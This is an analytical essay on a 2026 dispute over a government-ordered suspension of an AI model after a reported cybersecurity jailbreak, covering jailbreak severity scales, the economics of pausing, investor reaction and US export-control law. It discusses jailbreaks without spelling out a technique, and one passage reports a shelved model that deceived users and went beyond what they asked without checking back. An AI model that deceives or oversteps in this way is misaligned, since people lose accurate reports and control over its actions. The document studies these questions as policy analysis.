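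Anthropic changed its safeguards again in September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1 with what Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called adjusted safety interventions. According to its system card, the model still blocks risky dual-use work but allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. An ordinary customer could then apparently request much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June by getting past a safeguard.

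### Scoring the finding on a common scale

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to express how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June, and in early July it published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
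- *Breadth* is the number of different attack tasks that the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique or find it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated informational without further assessment.

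The ratings below apply the draft to what each side said in public. They are inferences, not scores that either side has issued.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's reading | On the officials' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero. Weaker models gave the same results | High. The technique opens part of a model that no other matches |
| Breadth | Low. It revealed several simple flaws, but through one type of task | Unknown, possibly high. Other safeguards might fail in the same way |
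| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate. People had to do several steps by hand | High. The model had already written one exploit |
| Discoverability | High. Anthropic itself called the jailbreak relatively simple | High. Amazon found it within three days of the launch |
| Result | Level 0, decided by the first line | Probably level 3 or 4 |

The two sides disagree mostly about capability gain. Anthropic rates the answers that Amazon's researchers received, while the officials rate what the model might provide to someone who pushed the technique further. This difference could put their ratings at opposite ends of the scale even if they agreed on discoverability and nearly agreed on ease of weaponisation.

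Even if both sides rated only the answers received, they would still have to choose a baseline to compare them with. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called the choice of baseline an open question in the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Anthropic's draft uses whatever tools exist on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

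The rule about zero capability gain also makes Anthropic's main defence in June decisive. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but a regulator might reasonably prefer a scale on which no single criterion can cancel the rest. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers one. This scale also has four criteria and treats capabilities that are already available as less severe, but it still considers the other criteria. It adds *depth*, which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. By that measure, AISI's result before the launch was worse than the finding Anthropic described.

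Anthropic is developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. While the models were still offline, White House officials told Politico that they were also working with the company on a way to rate such flaws and guide government intervention (*White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules*, 2026). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate ordinary security flaws.

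The scale has apparently not become a standard. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's published version is still labelled an early draft, and no final version seems to have replaced it. A related reporting channel is already in use, through which anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic and may publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on timing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes this channel as much more open than those of most other developers, but also as unpaid and limited to one kind of risk.

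### "Other models can do this too"

If an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi, taking Fable 5 offline protects almost nobody, and defenders lose a tool they were using. This argument is especially strong for Kimi, because no government can recall its published weights. The argument seems correct for the specific answers in Amazon's report.

It does not show how far the technique could reach, which was the officials' better question. Testers could check this fairly directly by repeating the Firefox exercise on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. If Fable 5 succeeded about as often as Opus 4.8, which managed 8.8%, the technique would not have given access to the capabilities that distinguish Mythos. If the rate rose towards the 88.4% that Mythos 5 achieved without safeguards, the officials would have been right to worry, however trivial the original examples were. Before the launch,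 Anthropic ran ExploitBench, a similar set of exploit-writing tasks, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them. Anthropic and CAISI had more than two weeks in June to try the Firefox exercise with Amazon's technique and may have done so, but neither has published a result.

Another weakness of the argument, which will matter more with time, is that its safety baseline falls whenever any developer releases a stronger or less protected model. If each company can point to the others, each jailbreak can look harmless by comparison while the help available to attackers keeps growing. A government worried about the total help available to attackers has reason to resist an argument that applies to every model separately. But that concern supports rules for the whole industry and does little to justify an order against one company.

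### "A known hole should be closed first"

The officials' argument is based on ordinary caution. Someone had found a simple way past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model, and others would probably find it too. A few days offline would cost Anthropic some sales, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid could do far more damage. A repair was also feasible, since Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks.

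If any known weakness in a model's safeguards justified a restriction, nearly every model would be restricted. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and the public could still use GPT-5.5 in June. Officials would answer that GPT-5.5 is less dangerous than Mythos. That is a good answer, but it implies that a known weakness is not enough and that its severity matters. AISI had also found a weakness in Fable 5 before the launch, so a strict version of the rule would have prevented its release. The administration may have wanted something like that. WIRED reported that it would let Fable 5 return only once nobody could bypass the safeguards, a condition that Anthropic believes no developer can meet.

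Software companies usually keep a flawed product on sale while they prepare a repair, and the person who found the flaw keeps quiet in the meantime. Companies act faster when attackers are already using the flaw. The open letter asks for the same approach to AI models, with "appropriate time given to remediate". Secrecy was still possible on 12 June because Amazon had reported the jailbreak to the government, not the public. Three days later, the order had made the jailbreak famous, and newspapers were describing how it worked.

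Officials also had milder options than removing the model. CNAS lists several, from fixing the specific vulnerability to limiting access to people who have verified their identity, and reserves a complete shutdown for the highest risk. Anthropic could have sent all security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days while CAISI tried the technique on harder tasks, though this would have annoyed many programmers. On the public evidence, the finding justified a temporary measure like this. It would have justified taking the whole model offline only if the technique had also worked on the harder tasks.

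## What a developer stands to lose: revenue, timing and reputation

A developer may agree that a finding deserves some response and still leave its model running, because it bears the losses from a pause while other people would suffer most of the damage from misuse. Simple algebra shows when this mismatch leads to a bad decision.

### A model of the decision to pause

Let *p* be the daily chance that leaving the model up leads to serious harm that a pause would have prevented, and let *H* be that harm in dollars. The expected harm per day is *pH*. The developer bears only a share *s* of it, through lawsuits, lost customers and damaged trust. A pause costs the developer *C* a day and its customers *K* a day.

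A developer that considers only its own losses pauses if *spH* is greater than *C*. A pause is worthwhile for everyone taken together if *pH* is greater than *C* + *K*. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected daily harm, *pH* | $20m | $2m |
| Developer's share of it, with *s* at 0.1 | $2m | $0.2m |
| Developer's daily loss from a pause, *C* | $5m | $5m |
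| Customers' daily loss from a pause, *K* | $8m | $8m |
| Does the developer pause? | No: $2m is less than $5m | No: $0.2m is less than $5m |
| Does a pause pay overall? | Yes: $20m is more than $13m | No: $2m is less than $13m |

The developer keeps the model up at both levels of risk. At the higher risk, a pause would save a net $7m a day. At the lower risk, the developer is right to keep the model up, because a pause would cost $11m a day more than it saved. Over 18 days, the length of the June suspension, leaving the model up at the higher risk would waste $126m, and pausing it at the lower risk would waste $198m.

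With these figures, a pause is worthwhile overall once *pH* exceeds $13m, but the developer pauses voluntarily only when it exceeds $50m. A government order to pause is therefore useful when *pH* is between $13m and $50m. Below that range the order costs more than it saves, and above it the developer would have paused anyway.

Making the developer bear more of the harm narrows the gap, but only up to a point. If *s* were 0.5, the developer would pause as soon as *pH* passed $10m. That is too early, because the developer still ignores the $8m a day that its customers lose. In this example, the two thresholds are equal when *s* is about 0.38.

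### Why the June quarrel was largely about *p*

The developer in the table makes the same choice at both levels of risk, so officials could learn little from Anthropic's refusal alone when it declined to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. A company would have refused whether it had checked the jailbreak and found it trivial, or knew it was dangerous and expected others to bear the damage.

Suppose *H* is $10bn, for an attack on the financial system of the kind that worried Bessent. The higher risk in the table is then a 1 in 500 chance each day, the lower risk is 1 in 5,000, and a pause breaks even at about 1 in 770. Nobody could measure chances that small for a model that had been on sale for three days, so each side argued about *p* from indirect evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models was an argument for a lower *p*, because a pause prevents nothing if the attacker can get the same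 help elsewhere. The officials' fear that the technique might reach further into Mythos was an argument for a higher one.

They had much less room to disagree about *H*. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public in April because of its hacking abilities, so it could hardly claim that the worst outcome was mild. It did point to customers' losses when it objected to recalling a product with so many users, but a large *K* matters only if *pH* is not much larger.

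A milder restriction would have made the disagreement less of an obstacle. Suppose that sending all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 removed 80% of the expected harm for a tenth of the cost of a full pause, or $1.3m a day. This would prevent $16m of harm a day at the higher risk and $1.6m at the lower, more than the restriction's cost in either case, so the two sides would not have needed to agree on *p* first. At the higher risk, the developer would even have had a selfish reason to offer the restriction, since it would lose $0.5m a day but avoid $1.6m of harm to itself.

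The threat of an order can also persuade a developer to pause voluntarily. If a voluntary pause lasts three days and a compulsory one lasts 18, they cost the developer $15m and $90m. A developer that sees more than a one-in-six chance of an order would therefore expect to save money by giving way, even if it thinks the jailbreak is harmless. But giving way may encourage officials to ask again. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a prediction by Linthicum, the cloud analyst, that Anthropic and the administration would make up within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later. He was wrong about the 48 hours. Still, a developer that expected a three-day pause every six weeks would lose about $130m a year, which makes resisting the first request look more sensible.

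### What the suspension cost in money and time

The real value of *C* in June is not public. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $185m a day, so the invented loss of $5m would be less than 3% of one day's revenue.

The suspension must have cost Anthropic far less than a full day's revenue each day. The other Claude models kept running, and a customer who went back to Opus 4.8 still paid Anthropic. Fable 5 had also been on sale too briefly to build up much revenue, so the company mostly lost sales it had hoped to make. But the suspension saved little money, because Anthropic owes the $895.4bn of computing commitments listed in the amended share filing whether or not a particular model is running. It could probably put idle servers to other uses, since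 in the following quarter it was short enough of capacity to spend $5bn on short-term computing.

The company-wide results do not isolate the effect of the suspension. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the suspension, and an operating loss of $567m in the third, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Rijo attributes the loss to the short-term computing, so it is not clear evidence of damage from the order. The second-quarter profit shows that the suspension did not ruin the company's finances, but not how much larger the profit would have been without it.

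Timing may have mattered more than lost sales. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in a crowded week for investors. OpenAI had confidentially filed for its own share offering the day before, and SpaceX, which owns a competing AI business, expected to start trading on the Friday, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. A company gets the attention of a launch only once. The loss also depends on how long a pause lasts, although the calculation above uses the same figure for every day. A programming team will probably wait two days for its favourite model, but after two weeks it may have rewritten its tools for a competitor's and have little reason to switch back.

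### Stopping a model before launch

Much of this changes when nobody outside the company is using the model yet, as when OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

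Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception, and it went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. Jain added that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as for customers. Keeping Astra off the market therefore addressed only part of the danger, because OpenAI's staff might still have used it.

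OpenAI's known loss is mainly time. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited perhaps about a month longer than planned for an improved model. Any figure for lost sales would be a guess, since nobody knows how many people would have paid for the model OpenAI shelved. The company also lost whatever training work it could not reuse.

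OpenAI had already lost time to safety precautions that summer. The company said it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used the time to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and one did not restart until 28 August. Earlier that month, the company had said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the original Astra model. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

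*K* is much smaller before a launch, because customers miss an improvement but no insurer or programmer loses a tool they already use. If *K* fell from $8m to $1m and nothing else changed, a delay would be worthwhile overall once *pH* passed $6m, compared with $13m for a model already in use. This supports doing the difficult testing early.

OpenAI's own loss from waiting must also have looked tolerable, because a smaller *K* would not by itself persuade a developer that thinks only of itself. OpenAI had no refunds to consider and no customers to win back. It could also describe the decision as proof that its tests worked, whereas admitting the same problem after a launch would suggest that they had failed.

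The comparison with Fable 5 is limited because OpenAI found the fault itself and chose its own remedy, while Anthropic faced a demand from officials over another company's finding. The faults also differed. A jailbreak needs someone to misuse the model, so Anthropic could argue that a would-be attacker had other options. That argument doesn't help a developer whose model deceives ordinary users unprovoked. OpenAI might have acted much as Anthropic did if the Treasury secretary had called three days after a launch.

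Because of competition, even an early delay hurts a developer. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepared to sell shares. A developer that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up or move further ahead. If they all pause together, that disadvantage largely disappears.

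### The damage to reputation on either side

Anthropic risked its reputation whichever way it answered on 12 June. If it kept Fable 5 running and someone used the jailbreak in a serious attack, people would remember that the government had warned the company and that its chief executive had said no. Even without such an attack, Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product above safety. That charge is especially damaging to Anthropic because safety is a large part of how it presents itself to customers, recruits and legislators.

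Withdrawing Fable 5 at once would have embarrassed Anthropic in a different way. The company had just published a long document explaining why Fable 5 was safe to release, and taking the model down three days later over one narrow jailbreak would have conceded that the launch was unsafe. Anthropic's own tests also showed that Opus 4.8 and even Haiku could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that justified withdrawing Fable 5, customers could reasonably ask why the older models were still on sale.

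A short pause "while we check" might have avoided most of this, but only if officials had described it the same way. Anthropic had little reason to expect that, because those officials had been attacking it for months.

Kahn argues that Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak but still made a poor political decision. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a Washington group that lobbies for AI regulation from the right, told him that the company had probably underestimated how much relationships and money matter in Washington. Steinhauser also thought that changing course might drive away employees and some of the consumers who had come to Claude because of the company's stand against the Pentagon. Anthropic has since tried to repair relations without giving up its positions. After the Pentagon dispute, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with Republican connections, and it has added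 several former Trump officials to its staff. These efforts suggest that Anthropic thinks official hostility could harm it.

### Did Anthropic act against its own warnings?

The accusation of inconsistency depends on Anthropic's earlier statements, which The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* traces. In January, Amodei published an essay calling AI a serious challenge to civilisation. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too powerful for public release. On 5 June it called for leading laboratories to slow down together, and four days later it released Fable 5. According to Kahn, an administration official told Politico that a company could not tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it.

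That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the government had no right to intervene, but Anthropic said in its reply on 12 June that the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in a statute. It objected that this order did not follow such a process. A company can consistently support such a law and refuse an informal request made without one, and Anthropic did not defy the order when it came.

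The other contradictions are also weaker than they look. Anthropic withheld Mythos when it had no classifiers it trusted to control the model's hacking abilities, and released Fable 5 once it believed it had them. In June it proposed a coordinated slowdown but did not offer to pause alone. It had also accepted commercial costs for the sake of safety, keeping two measures that a company interested only in sales would have dropped. In its statement, Anthropic said that keeping customers' data for 30 days carried "real costs" and that many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

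Anthropic tends to favour limits that also bind its competitors and to resist those that bind it alone. In February, it gave up its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and promised instead to match its competitors' efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This policy is coherent and arguably sensible, because a developer that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful company, but a company that wanted to protect its revenue would choose the same policy.

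The charge of inconsistency does hold over the burden of proof. Anthropic asks governments to prepare for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, arguing that waiting for a disaster would be reckless. When officials applied similar caution to Fable 5, Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak with a harmful result. It had good technical reasons to think this jailbreak was minor, but a company that takes its own warnings seriously should probably have offered some temporary limit while it investigated. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did so.

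Sacks's version also makes a claim about Anthropic's motive. The refusal alone doesn't show that Anthropic put sales above safety. Sacks would need evidence that Amodei believed the risk was high and kept the model running anyway. His criticism in June, that Anthropic took a danger too lightly, is also hard to reconcile with his earlier accusation that it exaggerated AI's dangers as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy. Both could be true at different times, but anyone who believed the earlier accusation should have wanted strong evidence of danger before supporting an export control.

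### What investors feared and what they paid

The order came at an awkward time for a share sale. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which US regulators review before a company can sell shares to the public. Eleven days later, its newly launched product was about to come off the market.

Commentators expected the order to complicate Anthropic's share sale. Semafor observed that it is hard to sell shares at a value of nearly $1 trillion when a key product isn't available. Roytburg wondered whether that value accounted for a government willing to switch off the product overnight. The forecasting firm FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to disclose the order as a new kind of risk, and that one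 extra round of questions from regulators could push the sale into 2027. But it raised its median forecast of the company's value 90 days after listing to $1.09 trillion.

The sale went ahead in November, within the autumn window that reporters had described in June. Anthropic had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in its amended prospectus, *S-1/A-2*, but sold at $83. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that employees and others may still claim, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965bn in May. The sale raised a record $81.3bn, more than the $75bn that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

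Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97, 17% higher than the IPO price, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

These are the best available measurements of how investors reacted, and they count against the gloomier predictions. The conflict did not stop the share sale, visibly delay it, or force Anthropic to accept a low price. But the June order may still have cost shareholders money. By November the model had been back on sale for more than four months, and investors might have paid more for a company that had never been through the dispute. FutureSearch was also not wrong to lower its estimate, because an event with a 78% chance usually happens. Comparing share prices on 11 June and 15 June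 would have been a better test, but Anthropic was still a private company then.

### What Anthropic told investors about the government

According to Business Standard, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that restrictions similar to the June order could follow, and that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors whatever the final outcome. Nolan adds that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Such protection would turn reputational damage into a direct cost, since a customer who fears another shutdown may want a refund clause or a lower price.

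Anthropic also warned investors that its public position on AI safety, which has helped build its reputation, could provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

These passages warn of possible losses rather than record actual ones. Companies list whatever might go wrong, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for not disclosing it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings about policy are routine, especially for government contractors. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including the possible end of humanity. The government passages are more informative than usual because they refer to events that had already happened.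 Even so, Anthropic wrote only that it "may experience" material revenue losses from the February order and the Pentagon's designation, not that it already had.

Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later. The amendment added the third-quarter results, so investors could compare them with the warnings before they bought. Revenue was $17.0bn in the first full quarter after the suspension, which would be unlikely if customers had left in large numbers. Some may have left or bought less, but the business remained very large.

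### Customers and recruits who approved

Some people liked Anthropic better for resisting the government. Kahn reports that many users dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude when OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract on terms that Anthropic had refused. Kahn also reports that employees, recruits and some customers see the company's refusal to flatter the White House as an advantage. Semafor wrote that most of Anthropic's earlier fights had improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to hire. Neither gives figures for how many users switched, how long they stayed, or any effect on recruitment.

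Most of this evidence concerns the Pentagon dispute and may not apply to what happened in June. People who download Claude to protest military surveillance get a working product and the satisfaction of taking a side. In June, businesses lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday night and received an apology. They may have admired Amodei's firmness, but they also learned that a dispute between him and the government could interrupt their work. Since businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, their opinion affects its income more than a surge in consumer downloads does.

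Popular support may have helped the share sale more directly. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), so its public reputation was of some use in selling stock. Nobody has shown how many of those buyers cared about either dispute.

A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, argues that Anthropic publicised its model's hacking abilities and accepted unusually strict limits, and that the government then punished it over a jailbreak that also worked on competitors' models. If other developers draw the same conclusion, they will have a reason to say less about what their models can do. Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" in which OpenAI might hesitate before its next launch. Ten days later, OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6,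 though at the government's request.

So far, there is less evidence for the fear that developers would hide dangerous abilities. In August, OpenAI told Axios that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, two months after officials had used Anthropic's similar warnings against Anthropic. However, OpenAI had better relations with the White House, and it disclosed the risk before it had any Astra customers to lose.

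## The government's legal power to order a restriction

Congress had passed no law that let the government take a dangerous AI model off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law when he wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted. It is unclear whether that law covers a person in Toronto who sends a question to a model on an American server, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

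### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, as the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations and keeps a list of sensitive items that need a licence for certain destinations. Its end-use rules can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the wrong people might use it for something dangerous.

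The regulations cover technical information as well as physical goods, so emailing the blueprint of a controlled machine to a factory in Shanghai is an export. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show the blueprint to a Chinese colleague in the same office, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

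BIS usually imposes a new licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can also impose one privately on a single company by sending an *is-informed letter*. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was of this type, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

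### From a licence requirement to a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick did not literally order Anthropic to switch anything off. The shutdown followed in five steps:

1. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic sent either model abroad, moved it between or within foreign countries, or released it to a foreign person in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists these terms and adds that they applied until BIS sent another letter.
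2. He made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign staff.
3. Anthropic could apply for a licence online, but under one of the rules Lutnick cited, BIS presumes that it will refuse.
4. Anthropic took the requirement to cover ordinary use of the models over the internet.
5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it stopped serving everyone.

The legal dispute is mostly about the fourth step. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On his reading, Anthropic could have kept both models online for customers everywhere. But Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the model offline was the aim. Two weeks later, he exempted a list of approved organisations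 from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That exemption would have had very little effect if hosted access had never needed a licence.

Commerce's earlier advice partly explains the fifth step. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had told a company that cloud providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because renting out computing power was not subject to export regulations. A developer that followed this advice had no export-law reason to collect its customers' nationalities before it needed them on 12 June.

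### Emerging technology: section 4817

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code lets the secretary begin with interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required." Congress therefore expected that a letter to one company might sometimes be enough.

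However, the power covers only technology the government has identified through a process described in the same section. The president leads this process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

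To rely on section 4817, Commerce would have to show that the two models, or some category that includes them, had been through that process. The models had been on sale for three days, so they could hardly have gone through it individually. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

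Interim controls would have a purpose even if they applied only to identified technology, because they would cover the months between identifying it and publishing a full rule. Commerce could object that an interim control is useless in an emergency if officials must first collect public comments. That is a reasonable complaint about the law, but it doesn't fit the text well.

### Military intelligence: section 744.22

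Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will benefit. The rule names six countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers others such as Iran and North Korea. It does not require the process in section 4817.

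The rule's definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different rule. A military-intelligence *end use* means developing, running or repairing weapons and other military items in support of a military-intelligence end user. Bessent was worried about attacks on the financial system, but ordinary criminals, such as a ransomware gang that attacked a bank for money, would not meet either definition.

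To use the rule against Anthropic, Commerce would have to show that the regulations cover the models, that giving someone access to them counts as exporting them, and that the risk of military-intelligence use is unacceptable. The risk is probably the easiest of these to show. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for it in what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities.

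Lutnick's letter did not mention the jailbreak or cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. The seriousness of Amazon's finding, which both sides had focused on all Friday, therefore had no clear place in the legal case. The finding could still matter indirectly, because a foreign agency would gain more from using Fable 5 if it could get past the safeguards. The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos would fit section 744.22 better, but only if the group belonged to or worked for the Chinese armed forces.

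Lutnick imposed a worldwide restriction immediately, which neither of his legal grounds supports on its own. Section 4817 can support controls on exports to any country, but the government has to identify the technology first. Section 744.22 lets BIS act immediately, but only against risks from particular countries.

### Use of a hosted model transfers no copy

A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to call a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

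This objection does not apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control limited to the weights would have let every customer keep using the model, and it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy a model through distillation, using only its answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, the possibility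 of distillation probably doesn't make sharing a model's answers one either. Distillation also takes a huge number of requests, so it is a better argument for limiting their volume than for refusing to give foreign nationals any answers.

Another reply is that a model's answers can leave the country, as they would if Fable 5 wrote an exploit for someone in Moscow. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of a model's answers. This seems to be the government's best theory, because the user clearly receives the answer.

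However, most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to stop only the dangerous ones. In his letter, Lutnick also named the models rather than a type of answer, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify the controlled items the models would help someone develop or use.

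In 2014, Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who runs a program on an American server uses it just as someone who has downloaded it does. A government that wants to keep a capability from an adversary has little reason to care where the program runs. This is a good argument for changing the law, but the existing rules depend on what a company transfers.

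### Commerce's advice of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS had answered similar questions from companies three times, in letters called advisory opinions. The 2009 opinion was followed by one in 2011, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarised, and by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014).

| Year | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
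| 2009 | Do the regulations cover a company that rents out computing power over the internet? | No, provided it sends the customer no controlled software or technology |
| 2011 | Does a cloud provider need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintain its systems? | No, because the provider is not exporting anything |
| 2014 | Is it an export when a foreign customer uses software on an American server without downloading it? | It is not an export of software |

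All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about them at the end of June 2026, and companies across the industry relied on them. The 2014 opinion covers the case most similar to Fable 5, because its customers also used the provider's own software. The customers in the 2009 opinion rented computers to run their own programs.

Commerce can point to several gaps in this advice. The 2014 opinion added that there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement, even though there was no export of software. Learn Export Compliance notes that under the 2011 opinion, foreign staff might still need a licence if they had access to controlled software or technology. In 2009, BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, and nobody was then selling a service that could write exploits. These gaps leave room for a new interpretation, but they gave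 Anthropic little reason to expect one.

According to the 2009 opinion, an American company needs a licence even for a service that exports nothing if it knows that the service will directly assist with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added limits on Americans' activities connected with military intelligence. An order based on such limits could have avoided the question of what a hosted model exports. But Lutnick did not cite them as a ground, and rules about what an American knowingly assists would be hard to apply to every foreign customer at once.

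### The Remote Access Security Act

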